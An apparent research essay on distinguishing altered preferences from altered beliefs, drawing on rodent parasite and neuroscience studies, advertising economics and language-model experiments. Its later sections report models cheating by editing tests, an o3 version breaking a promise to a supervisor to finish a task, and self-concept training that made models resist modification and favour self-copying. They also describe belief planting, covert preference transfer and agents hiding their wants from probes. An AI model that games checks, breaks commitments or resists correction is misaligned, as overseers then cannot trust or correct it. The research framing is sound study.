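| Can't detect cat odour | treats it as neutral | still avoids it | normal |
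| Poor sense of smell | treats it as neutral | treats it as neutral | slow |

Most of the explanations predict that an animal will stop avoiding cat urine, so observing this does little to distinguish between them. Attraction to the urine is more informative because it shows that the animal notices the smell.

### Signs of attraction in the brain

In *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii Infected Rats*, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) looked for signs of attraction in the brains of 36 male rats, half of them infected. Six weeks after infection, they clipped a towel with bobcat urine above the cages of some rats for 20 minutes. The other rats spent 20 minutes with a female in heat, separated from her by a divider with holes. The researchers killed the rats and counted the neurons that contained c-Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being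 active.

Rats infected with the parasite Toxoplasma spent more time exploring cat urine than healthy rats did. The urine also produced more activity in the part of their amygdala that responds most strongly to possible mates, about as much as a female produced in healthy rats. House and colleagues concluded that the infection creates a kind of sexual attraction to the smell, which competes with the rats' fear of it.

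The fear response had not disappeared. Activity in a part of the hypothalamus that controls defensive behaviour was higher in the infected rats than in healthy ones, whether they were exposed to cat urine or to a female. The sexual interpretation is also uncertain, because the amygdala region responds to other social smells. House and colleagues compared infected rats with healthy ones but did not compare responses to cat urine and a clean towel, so their behavioural result is consistent with either a weakened aversion or a reversed preference.

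### Lost aversion without the parasite

Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii*, did include a neutral comparison, rabbit urine. They put each mouse in a box with a dish of bobcat or rabbit urine at one end and tracked its movements with infrared beams for an hour. They tested ten male mice per group three weeks, two months and four months after infection.

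Healthy mice divided their time about equally between the two ends when the dish held rabbit urine, but kept away from bobcat urine. Infected mice treated bobcat urine much as they treated rabbit urine. Every infected mouse showed the effect, and it didn't fade. After a night without food, infected mice took about as long as healthy mice to find a biscuit buried in their bedding (109 and 123 seconds on average for the two infected groups, against 96 for the healthy mice). Their sense of smell was therefore not poor in general, though they may have been unable to detect cats in particular.

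One of the two strains was weakened so that the immune system could clear it. At the end of the experiment, Ingram and colleagues found neither parasites nor inflammation in the brains of mice infected with this strain, yet these mice feared cat urine no more than the other infected mice did. The infection seems to have made a lasting change within its first three weeks. An adversary who alters a preference may therefore be long gone by the time anyone observes the agent, and removing the cause won't necessarily restore the preference.

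The animals' preference for the smell had risen from below the baseline to roughly level with it, which is more than a slight weakening of the aversion but not a reversal.

### Is the change specific to cats?

In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) found that infected mice were attracted to the smell of bobcat in their first test, but then cast doubt on what this meant. The mice could stay in a hideaway or go into an exposed compartment. Infected mice spent more time in the exposed compartment when it smelled of bobcat than when it didn't. Healthy mice varied, and as a group didn't clearly avoid the smell.

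The second test had four compartments, which smelled of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and the mouse itself. Healthy mice mostly stayed with their own smell. Infected mice left it more readily, but they spent the extra time with the fox and guinea pig smells and showed no particular attraction to bobcat.

The two results are compatible, because an animal can prefer an option to doing nothing and still prefer another option more. But they suggest that the infected mice were curious about smells in general. In other tests, these mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, more readily approached an anaesthetised rat (rats prey on mice), and quickly touched an experimenter's hand, which healthy mice avoided and sometimes tried to bury. Boillat and colleagues concluded that the infection causes a general loss of fear, and called the idea that it selectively removes the fear of cats a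 "myth".

A general loss of fear also makes it harder to show that natural selection produced the change, because we would expect a change that evolved to benefit the parasite to affect fear of cats specifically. Boillat and colleagues also infected mice with *Neospora caninum*, a related parasite that reproduces in dogs and their relatives. Those mice avoided predators, including foxes, as healthy mice do. Another parasite, *Eimeria vermiformis*, does make mice less wary of predators, although it lives in the gut and doesn't need a predator to complete its life cycle. So a loss of fear can be a side effect of infection. As Boillat and colleagues note, it could still benefit *Toxoplasma*, because a general loss of fear includes fear of cats.

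Illness may explain part of what Boillat and colleagues found. The mice with the most cysts and the strongest signs of inflammation had changed the most, and the parasite strain came from a group that Ingram and colleagues had stopped using because it made their mice too sick. Latifi and Flegr think mice are a poor model for the mild, lifelong infection usual in other animals, but still describe fatal attraction as highly specific. House and colleagues likewise cite earlier experiments in which infected rats kept their normal fear of other predators.

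Other evidence is mixed on whether infection specifically reduces animals' aversion to cats. Wana, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats*, gave rats a choice of four smells for ten minutes. The infected rats spent about 40% more time near cat urine than near dog urine, but they spent the most time near their own smell. The groups were small, and individual rats varied a lot. The infected rats were also less anxious in general. Latifi and Flegr report that infected chimpanzees lost their aversion to the urine of leopards, which hunt them, but not to that of lions or tigers. *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive for Toxoplasma gondii* (2025) links infection to a behavior that doesn't help the parasite reach cats. That study can't show whether the infection came before the behavior, because deer that spend time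 near people may also be more exposed to the parasite.

Most of this evidence supports a weakened or lost aversion to cat smell. Vyas notes that only some infected animals develop an attraction, and no experiment has shown convincingly that those animals want the smell rather than just exploring. The mechanism is also unsettled. Infection raises testosterone in male rats, and castrating them beforehand prevents the change, which suggests that the infection acts through the systems that control motivation. But infected females lose their aversion too, and *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (2025) still describes the mechanisms as elusive.

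### Changing the outcome or breaking the link

A rat can't report whether it approaches something because of what it wants or because of what it believes. Psychologists use two standard procedures to help tell which, both developed largely by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits across psychiatric disorders* explains that, according to Dickinson and Balleine, a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action leads to with the value of that outcome. Each procedure changes either the knowledge or the value and leaves the other alone.

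*Outcome revaluation* changes how much an animal values an outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals in goal-directed behavior* describes a typical experiment. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat as many pellets as it likes, so that it no longer wants them, and gives it a choice between the lever and the chain. Neither delivers food during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new about them. If it now prefers the chain, it must have been pressing the lever because it wanted pellets.

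*Contingency degradation* changes the rat's belief about what pressing the lever does. The experimenter starts to deliver pellets whether or not the rat presses. The rat likes pellets as much as before, but once it learns that pressing no longer makes a difference, it presses less.

Put simply, the value of pressing is

[P(pellet if it presses) − P(pellet if it doesn't)] × u(pellet)

Suppose a food pellet has a utility of 5 to a rat and arrives with probability 0.4 if the rat presses a lever, and never otherwise. Pressing is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. Letting the rat eat its fill reduces the pellet's utility to 0, and giving free pellets can make a pellet equally likely whether or not the rat presses. Either procedure reduces the value of pressing to 0. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* used both on the same animals.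 If a rat keeps pressing after both, its behaviour is a habit or something like an override.

Revaluation at the door would also let the observer learn which outcome the agent is going in for, without having to offer it B. If the observer gives the agent so much of the prize that it no longer wants any, the deceived agent values entering at 0.2 × (−10) = −2 and the agent with the weakened aversion values it at −0.8, so both stay out. The agent with the reversed preference still goes in, because B alone makes entering worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

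Rats don't always act on a new want immediately, however. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes hungry rats that learned to get pellets with one action and sugar solution with another. Experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry, which should have made the solution more attractive. The rats worked harder for it only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. They apparently had to discover by experience how much they now wanted it. An observer who tests an altered agent before it has tried B could therefore miss the alteration. An observer who tests it afterwards might think the agent had only learned something about B, even though an unaltered agent would have found B just as bad as before after trying it.

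### A sudden craving for salt

Rats can respond to a signal for an outcome much faster than they adjust their actions. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge taught 12 rats that when a particular metal lever slid into the cage, a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea would follow. The water went into their mouths through a tube, because rats won't normally drink it. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third before nothing. The rats soon learned to retreat from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

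After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without salt. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats had lost much of their attraction to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water since the day of the craving.

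The rats came to value salt differently, and a false belief can't explain the change. They approached the lever because they knew it meant salt, and nobody had given them evidence that salt would now taste good. This makes the experiment the clearest example among these of an outcome crossing the baseline.

Whether a *fundamental* preference changed depends on how we describe the outcome. Someone who prefers lemonade in hot weather doesn't change their tastes when the sun comes out. We could likewise say that the rats had always preferred to have salt when they were short of it and to avoid it when they weren't, and that the injections only moved them from one situation to the other. This description is reasonable for a need that rats have evolved to meet. But it treats the rat's body as part of its circumstances, so an adversary who can change the body could produce almost any want without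 "altering a preference".

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a formula for such changes. Leaving out rewards that come later, it is

pull of the signal = r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ represents its present bodily state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull equals r. If r is −2, the signal becomes attractive once κ is above about 7.4. The addition matters, because multiplying −2 by a positive number could never make it positive. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't predict which signals will reverse. To fit the results, κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the others.

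### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, one of the two researchers behind the salt experiment, distinguishes "wanting" from "liking". Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the pull that makes an animal approach something and work for it. Liking is the pleasure of getting it, which researchers measure in rats by facial reactions. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes sugar, and gapes when it tastes something disgusting.

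In the salt experiment, wanting and liking both increased, so it doesn't show wanting without liking. When the rats tasted the very salty water again, they showed about forty times as many signs of liking as before, and most had already shown some when they saw the lever. To separate wanting from liking, Berridge's group used something painful.

### Drawn to a rod that gives shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them through an implanted fibre. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. The laser came on whenever the rat was within 2 cm of the rod.

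Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. Many tried to bury it. The stimulated rats kept coming back and took an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. They also sniffed and chewed the rod. When Warlow and colleagues put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod. In a different chamber, stimulated rats worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod.

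The experimenters could also choose which reward the rats preferred. When rats had a choice between sugar and cocaine, those that received the laser with sugar chose sugar 87% of the time, and those that received it with cocaine chose cocaine just as often. Control rats had no clear preference. The new preference matched the experimenters' aim, as we would expect from a deliberate alteration. This pattern is very hard to establish for *Toxoplasma*.

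Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the shock-rod experiment and found that activating only the neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor was enough to reproduce the effect. The table gives the average number of shocks per session. Sessions ended early if a rat reached 20 shocks.

| | Laser on (days 1–3) | Laser off (day 4) | Laser on again (day 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
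| All types of neuron | 13.9 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| D1 neurons only | 14.5 | 2.1 | 11.5 |

Control rats averaged about 1.8 shocks per session over the first three days. The stimulated rats went back to avoiding the rod almost as soon as the stimulation stopped, unlike the mice that stayed unafraid after losing their parasites.

The stimulation might have prevented the rats from learning that the rod would hurt them, even though some took a dozen shocks in a day and returned the next. The day without the laser doesn't rule this out. The rats took two or three shocks before they gave up, about as many as control rats took on their first day (3.2), so they could have been learning about the rod for the first time. In a separate experiment by Warlow and colleagues, a tone warned of a shock that the rats couldn't avoid. When the laser came on with the tone, the rats froze for longer, and they later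 avoided a smell associated with the shocks. So the stimulation doesn't generally stop rats from learning what hurts, and it can even strengthen their fear.

That result also makes it unlikely that the laser simply numbed the pain, as does the fact that the stimulated rats still flinched at each shock. They weren't just putting up with the shocks to get the laser, either. Many wouldn't work for the laser alone, yet these rats were nearly as attracted to the rod as the rest. Any rat could also have had the laser without shocks by staying close to the rod without touching it, but none did. The stimulated rats were no more attracted than the controls to a similar rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks, so the shock somehow contributed to the attraction. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation amplifies whatever already arouses strong feelings, good or bad, and that the situation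 determines whether the result is desire or fear.

The rats didn't necessarily want to feel pain. Warlow and colleagues distinguish "wanting what hurts" from "wanting to be hurt", because the rats examined the rod closely and sometimes seemed to hold a paw back. If B is being at the rod, it went from below the baseline to above it while the laser was on, but if B is the shock, there may have been no reversal.

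The rats also seem to have wanted the rod without liking what it did to them, though the evidence about liking is indirect. The evidence is mainly their flinches, their stronger fear in the other experiment, and an earlier study in which the same stimulation made rats pursue sugar more intensely without increasing their facial signs of pleasure. Not everyone accepts that wanting and liking can separate in this way. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) sets out the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that whatever makes something a goal also makes it rewarding to obtain. The paper calls the separation "apparent" and describes "wanting" as a conditioned tendency to approach signals of reward.

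If Rolls is right, the laser might have changed something closer to the planner than to the rats' preferences. But the stimulated rats climbed over an unfamiliar obstacle to reach a rod they couldn't see, which looks more like pursuing a goal than like an automatic movement. If a preference is a mental state that causes choices, the laser gave the rats a new one, whether or not they enjoyed satisfying it.

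## What has been found in people and in language models?

Economists have long disagreed about what advertising does to people, and *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) divides their answers into three views. On the persuasive view, advertisements change what people like. On the informative view, they tell people which products exist and what those products are like. On the complementary view, which fits Stigler and Becker's idea of fixed tastes, people's tastes stay the same, but they value a product more when it is advertised, perhaps because other people will recognise the brand. The persuasive view describes a change in preferences, while the informative view describes a change in beliefs, which may come from true information.

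### Advertising a new yogurt

Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, used purchase records to test whether advertisements inform people or change how much they enjoy a product. Information should mainly affect people who have never tried the product, because those who have tried it already know what it is like. Prestige or an attractive image should affect both groups.

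In the door example, an experienced buyer is like an agent that has already looked into the room and seen B. The forged note no longer affects its choice, but raising the utility of B to 1.25 does. With enough data, even a change that only weakened the agent's aversion to B would be detectable. If the agent's choices are slightly random, as in the example of the room with a garden, raising the utility of B from −10 to −1 increases its chance of going in from about 1 in 22,000 to 27%.

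The product was Yoplait 150, a new yogurt. Adamopoulos (2011) summarises the data and estimates in lecture slides that share the study's title. The data cover 2,000 households in two markets from 1986 to 1988, with their purchases, weekly prices and the television advertisements that reached each household. Nobody had tried the brand at the start, and people couldn't distort the figures by stocking up because yogurt doesn't keep. The table shows how strongly advertising affected the decision to buy, with standard errors in brackets.

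| | Simple model | Model with lasting differences between consumers |
|---|---|---|
| People who had never bought the brand | 2.04 (0.72) | 2.31 (0.78) |
| People who had bought it before | 0.90 (0.64) | 0.43 (1.21) |
| Difference | 1.14 | 1.87 |

For the average person new to the brand, one more 30-second commercial a week had the same effect as cutting the price by 10 cents. The effect of advertising shrank as people bought the yogurt more often. Ackerberg concluded that the advertisements worked mainly by informing people.

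However, the estimates for experienced buyers are too imprecise to rule out a change of taste. In the second model, the 95% confidence interval for these buyers runs from about −1.9 to 2.8, so advertising might have affected them as much as it did new buyers. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference of 1.87 has a standard error of about 1.4 and could well be due to chance.

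Experienced buyers are also not a random sample. Someone may buy often because of the advertisements or because they liked the brand from the start. Adamopoulos raises this problem and mentions correcting for it with average advertising intensity.

The test also rests on a questionable assumption, that an attractive image affects people whether or not they know the product. Advertisements might change tastes most easily in people whose tastes aren't yet settled, and then a change of taste would also fade with experience. Conversely, an advertisement can inform an experienced buyer about a new flavour. Even a strong response from experienced buyers wouldn't have shown that their tastes had changed, because on the complementary view they would be buying a different outcome, yogurt with prestige.

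Ackerberg returned to the question in *Advertising, Learning, and Consumer Choice in Experience Good Markets*, which also uses data on individual households' grocery purchases and exposure to advertising. The study models how consumers learn about a product over time, allows advertising to influence them through both information and prestige, and again finds that it mainly informed them. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies are by the same economist and concern groceries that people can judge by trying them. Advertisements for a drink everybody already knows give people much less information, so we can't assume they work the same way.

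### Do a model's stated beliefs explain its decisions?

Ackerberg had to infer what shoppers knew from what they had bought. Researchers can ask a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, with nothing carried over from the first to the second. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to test whether the probabilities that models state could be the beliefs behind their decisions.

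They gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely a certain condition was. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, each with 200 cases repeated five times. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

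If a stated probability really is the model's belief, it should reflect everything the model knows that bears on the decision. If an agent says "0.5" at many doors, but B is behind 30% of the ones it enters and 70% of the ones it refuses, the agent evidently knows more about where B is than it says. As the stated probability rises, decisions should also shift consistently towards actions that are worth more when the condition is present.

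Neither test requires the researchers to know the model's preferences. The tests assume only that its utilities depend on the action and on whether the patient has the condition, not on other details of the description. Without this assumption, a preference for diagnosing patients with certain descriptions could explain any pattern of decisions, even if the model had no beliefs about disease.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, mostly by a small amount. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and may have stayed flat at some points in six. Only Llama's decisions on the fever task clearly failed this test.

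Yamin and colleagues also checked whether, when the models learned a further fact about a patient, their stated probabilities followed the rule about averages that limits honest persuasion. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

Stated beliefs would be very useful to an observer at the door, because deception changes the probability that the agent states for B, while preference alteration changes how high that probability can be before the agent stays out. The original agent goes in as long as its probability for B is below 1/3. An agent with a weakened aversion, for which B is worth −1, goes in as long as the probability is below 5/6, and one with a reversed preference always goes in.

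But the stated probabilities can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose an agent always reports 1 − p when it believes the probability of B is p. It passes because its reports contain all its information and its decisions follow them consistently. The observer sees it go in only when it reports a probability above 2/3, and concludes that it likes B and dislikes the prize. Checking the rooms would show that its reports are backwards, but that wouldn't prove deception, because an honest agent can also have false beliefs. Yamin and colleagues prove that their two tests capture everything that stated beliefs and decisions can reveal without further assumptions about utilities. They acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting.

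### Known odds help less than expected

Without stated beliefs, the observer has to infer both beliefs and utilities from choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied how well this works with a realistic amount of data. In Helzner's model, the chance of choosing an option r is proportional to

exp(α × EU(r))

where α is the agent's *sensitivity* to expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it becomes more likely to choose the best option. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The agent's beliefs about an option depend on the option's features, with weights that the observer has to estimate.

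Helzner simulated agents with known beliefs and utilities, then tried to recover both from the agents' choices. Sensitivity was fairly easy to recover, but beliefs and utilities were not, because an error in one can offset an error in the other.

Helzner then added lotteries with known odds, as in Cheung and Wang's method. In theory, the choices determine the utilities if there are enough sufficiently different lotteries. In 100 simulations, Helzner compared 50 choices under uncertainty with a mixture of 25 such choices and 25 choices between lotteries. The mixture narrowed the range of plausible utilities by only about 0.8% and didn't measurably reduce the error. However, increasing the number of choices under uncertainty from 25 to 50 cut the error in sensitivity by 27%.

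The door example suggests one reason for this. On Helzner's scale, B is worth 0 and the prize 1, so staying out is worth 2/3 to the original agent and 1/6 to the agent with the weakened aversion. The simulated agents typically had a sensitivity of around 1, so they would choose the prize over B only 73% of the time. Offered a choice between staying out and a coin toss between B and the prize, the original agent would stay out 54% of the time and the other agent 42%. Over 25 offers, they would differ by about three choices, which could easily be due to chance. If both had a sensitivity of 20, the original agent would stay out 97% of the time and the other 0.1%, and an observer could tell them apart after one or two offers.

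The lottery method is therefore still promising for an agent that chooses consistently, especially if the observer picks informative lotteries, which Helzner didn't try to do. In an application to real language models, Helzner assumed beforehand that sensitivity on one task would be around 20.

In that application, Helzner asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models, to choose insurance claims to investigate and to choose between gambles. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The data supported an effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task, and were inconclusive in the others. Helzner left lotteries with known odds out of the analysis and couldn't have recovered the models' beliefs. The analysis had at least 64 adjustable numbers for beliefs, while the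 options supplied only 29 independent comparisons.

An observer would have to adapt this model before using it to detect an adversary. The model fixes the order of the outcomes in advance, so it can't represent a reversal if B starts at the bottom. A weakened aversion could also look like a change in the planner. Raising B from −10 to −1 shrinks the distance between the worst and best outcomes from 15 units to 6. Since Helzner's scale always runs from 0 to 1, an agent that responds to each unit as before will seem to have lost more than half its sensitivity.

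### Planting beliefs

Researchers can also change a language model themselves and study the effects. Slocum and colleagues found that training on invented documents can give a model false beliefs that it uses in new tasks and defends when challenged. Other experiments show how far the effects of such training can spread.

*Social Priors* (2026) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 32B, on documents that described the intentions of people who use AI assistants. The models' stated beliefs about users changed to match. This happened in Qwen even when documents about antisocial users made up only 1% of the training text. The training also changed the model's answers to a 99-item questionnaire about what the world is like in general. If such a model became less cooperative, an observer might think it cared less about people when it had instead come to expect worse of them.

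A belief can also change how often a model expresses needs of its own. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training models on reactions that someone with a certain belief might have. Models that had learned to believe they were worthless expressed such needs less often than models that had learned to believe they were worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in most comparisons. The difference was smaller for other pairs of positive and negative beliefs. To an observer, this change could look like a loss of desire.

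*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on the difference between beliefs and wants. The researchers trained models on descriptions of the models themselves, and found that even descriptions without any preferences or goals could change which options the models said they preferred. Some models became more likely to reject modifications to themselves and to approve of copying themselves. These new preferences may be derived. For example, a model that already wanted to continue existing, and came to believe that it *was* its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), would have a reason to protect them. Or the description may have caused a new fundamental preference without giving a reason for it, as in the example of the letter about a loved one's death. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, and it measured only the models' answers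 to imagined scenarios, not what they would do.

### Planting a preference with numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a way to give a model an apparent preference for something without mentioning that thing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then trained a second model, the "student", on 10,000 of these lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

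This can't be ordinary persuasion, because the numbers contain no evidence about wolves or cats that a reader could use. It may not be a pure preference alteration either, because the effect depends heavily on the *system prompt*, a short text that tells the model who it is before the conversation begins. The table shows how often students that learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. Each row uses the training setting that worked best for that prompt.

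| Prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A student model that mentioned wolves almost every time when the prompt gave it one name hardly ever mentioned them when the prompt gave it another. Nief and colleagues also found the effect only when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. When they switched off the added weights at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect vanished.

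This is weak evidence of a new preference. The researchers counted how often a word appeared and didn't give the students any choices that would affect wolves. A student might have learned only to produce the word after a familiar prompt, which would be a change in its planner. We also can't conclude that planted preferences are generally more fragile than planted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of documents that openly asserted a claim, and a fair comparison would need equally direct training for a preference.

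### Changing beliefs to find out what a model wants

Planting a belief in a model can also help reveal what it is pursuing. Suppose a model writes code the way its users like. It may want to please them, or it may want a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work during training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the model would behave the same way in either case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two motives by changing what the model believes about the grader.

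They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each side prefers but never how an AI responds, so the model can't simply imitate them. If R is how often a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

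logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where logit R is the logarithm of the odds, R/(1 − R). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences because the model may otherwise infer one party's preference from the other's. In an early attempt, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and started using comprehensions.

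Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on preferences they had created themselves. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Each version learned from examples of the model following an instruction to act for that party, with the instruction removed. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader over users in three of four groups of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues think its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. They also acknowledge that all three versions may have learned surface patterns instead of deep preferences.

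They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

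| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The same pair of beliefs made much more difference to the later version than to the earlier one, so the training between the two versions seems to have made the model give more weight to the grader's verdict. The model also increasingly sided with the grader on questions of coding style, while its choices between other parties changed little.

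An observer at the door could use the same approach by planting a probability for B of 0.2 in one copy of an agent and 0.8 in another. The original agent goes in only at 0.2, while an agent with a weakened aversion or a reversed preference goes in at both. If the planted probability is raised to 0.95, only the one with the reversed preference still goes in. The observer doesn't need to know what the agent believed beforehand, because the planted belief replaces it.

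This works only if the documents change nothing but the intended belief. In the o3 experiment, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes only side effects that are the same in both. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues looked for evidence of this and several other explanations and found that none could account for the results, but they studied only one training run. Models also sometimes failed to recall the planted belief during a task, so finding no difference doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to the grader.

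The method gave sensible results for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. In a comparison of comprehensions and loops, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

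Højmark and colleagues don't try to determine whether a model's preference for the grader's approval is fundamental or derived from another goal, such as avoiding modification. Planting a further belief might help, for instance that the grader's scores no longer affect the model. A model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to seek it.

In a discussion on the LessWrong page *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers suggests that the method could also check for "secret loyalties". This would directly test whether an adversary had trained a model to serve them, but the researchers haven't tried it yet.

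### Looking inside a model

An observer with access to a model's internals can read its choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated trials. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the mechanism that turns a list of options into a choice can be inspected, and shows that its output exactly fits a standard economic model of random choice. Reading the probabilities directly removes sampling error, but it doesn't separate the model's beliefs from its wants.

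*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks for a representation of value earlier in the computation. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the models' internal activity. They tested whether the probe's output changed when a model's evaluation of a task changed, and whether pushing the activity in the direction the probe had found changed the model's choices. The second test matters because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The researchers concluded that the direction represents how the model evaluates tasks.

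If a probe like this worked in the door example, its reading for "enter" would rise from −7 to 2 after either the forged note or the change in B's utility. To tell these apart, the observer would have to apply the probe to "B for certain", where it should read −10 in the deceived agent and 1.25 in the agent with the reversed preference. This would be an internal version of offering the agent B, and it might reveal the reversed preference even in an agent that would refuse the offer to hide what it wants. But the researchers trained the probe on the model's own choices, so if the agent was already hiding its wants when it made those choices, the probe would predict the preferences it was pretending to have. An observer could train the probe before the adversary arrives, but the adversary's training might then change how the agent represents value.

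Internal activity can also reveal motives that don't appear in a model's output. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was evidently using that representation.

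It is still unclear which internal states should count as a model's beliefs and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can guess an animal's basic drives, such as feeding and mating, fairly safely, but we don't know which drives to look for in a language model, if it has any. The paper adds that when a model only talks, we can easily catch it contradicting itself, but there are no separate actions to show which statement it believes. This problem is less serious for models that act as agents, because we can compare what they say with what they do. For example, the late version of o3 promised not to use the editing tool and then used it.

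## Is the new preference the agent's own?

Suppose an observer has established that an adversary raised the utility of B from −10 to 1.25, and knows how to change it back. Going through the door is worth 2 by the agent's new utilities and −7 by its old ones. The observer can predict what the agent will do using only the new utilities. But the observer has to decide which utilities to judge by before saying whether the adversary harmed the agent, or whether to restore its old preference when it would give something up to keep the new one.

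### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An example by Carroll and colleagues shows how much depends on this decision. It uses their Dynamic Reward MDP, the model in which an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function. At each step, the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or leaves him alone, which returns him to his original state.

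| | Reward to Bob as he was | Reward to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows him theories | −100 | 100 |
| The system leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |

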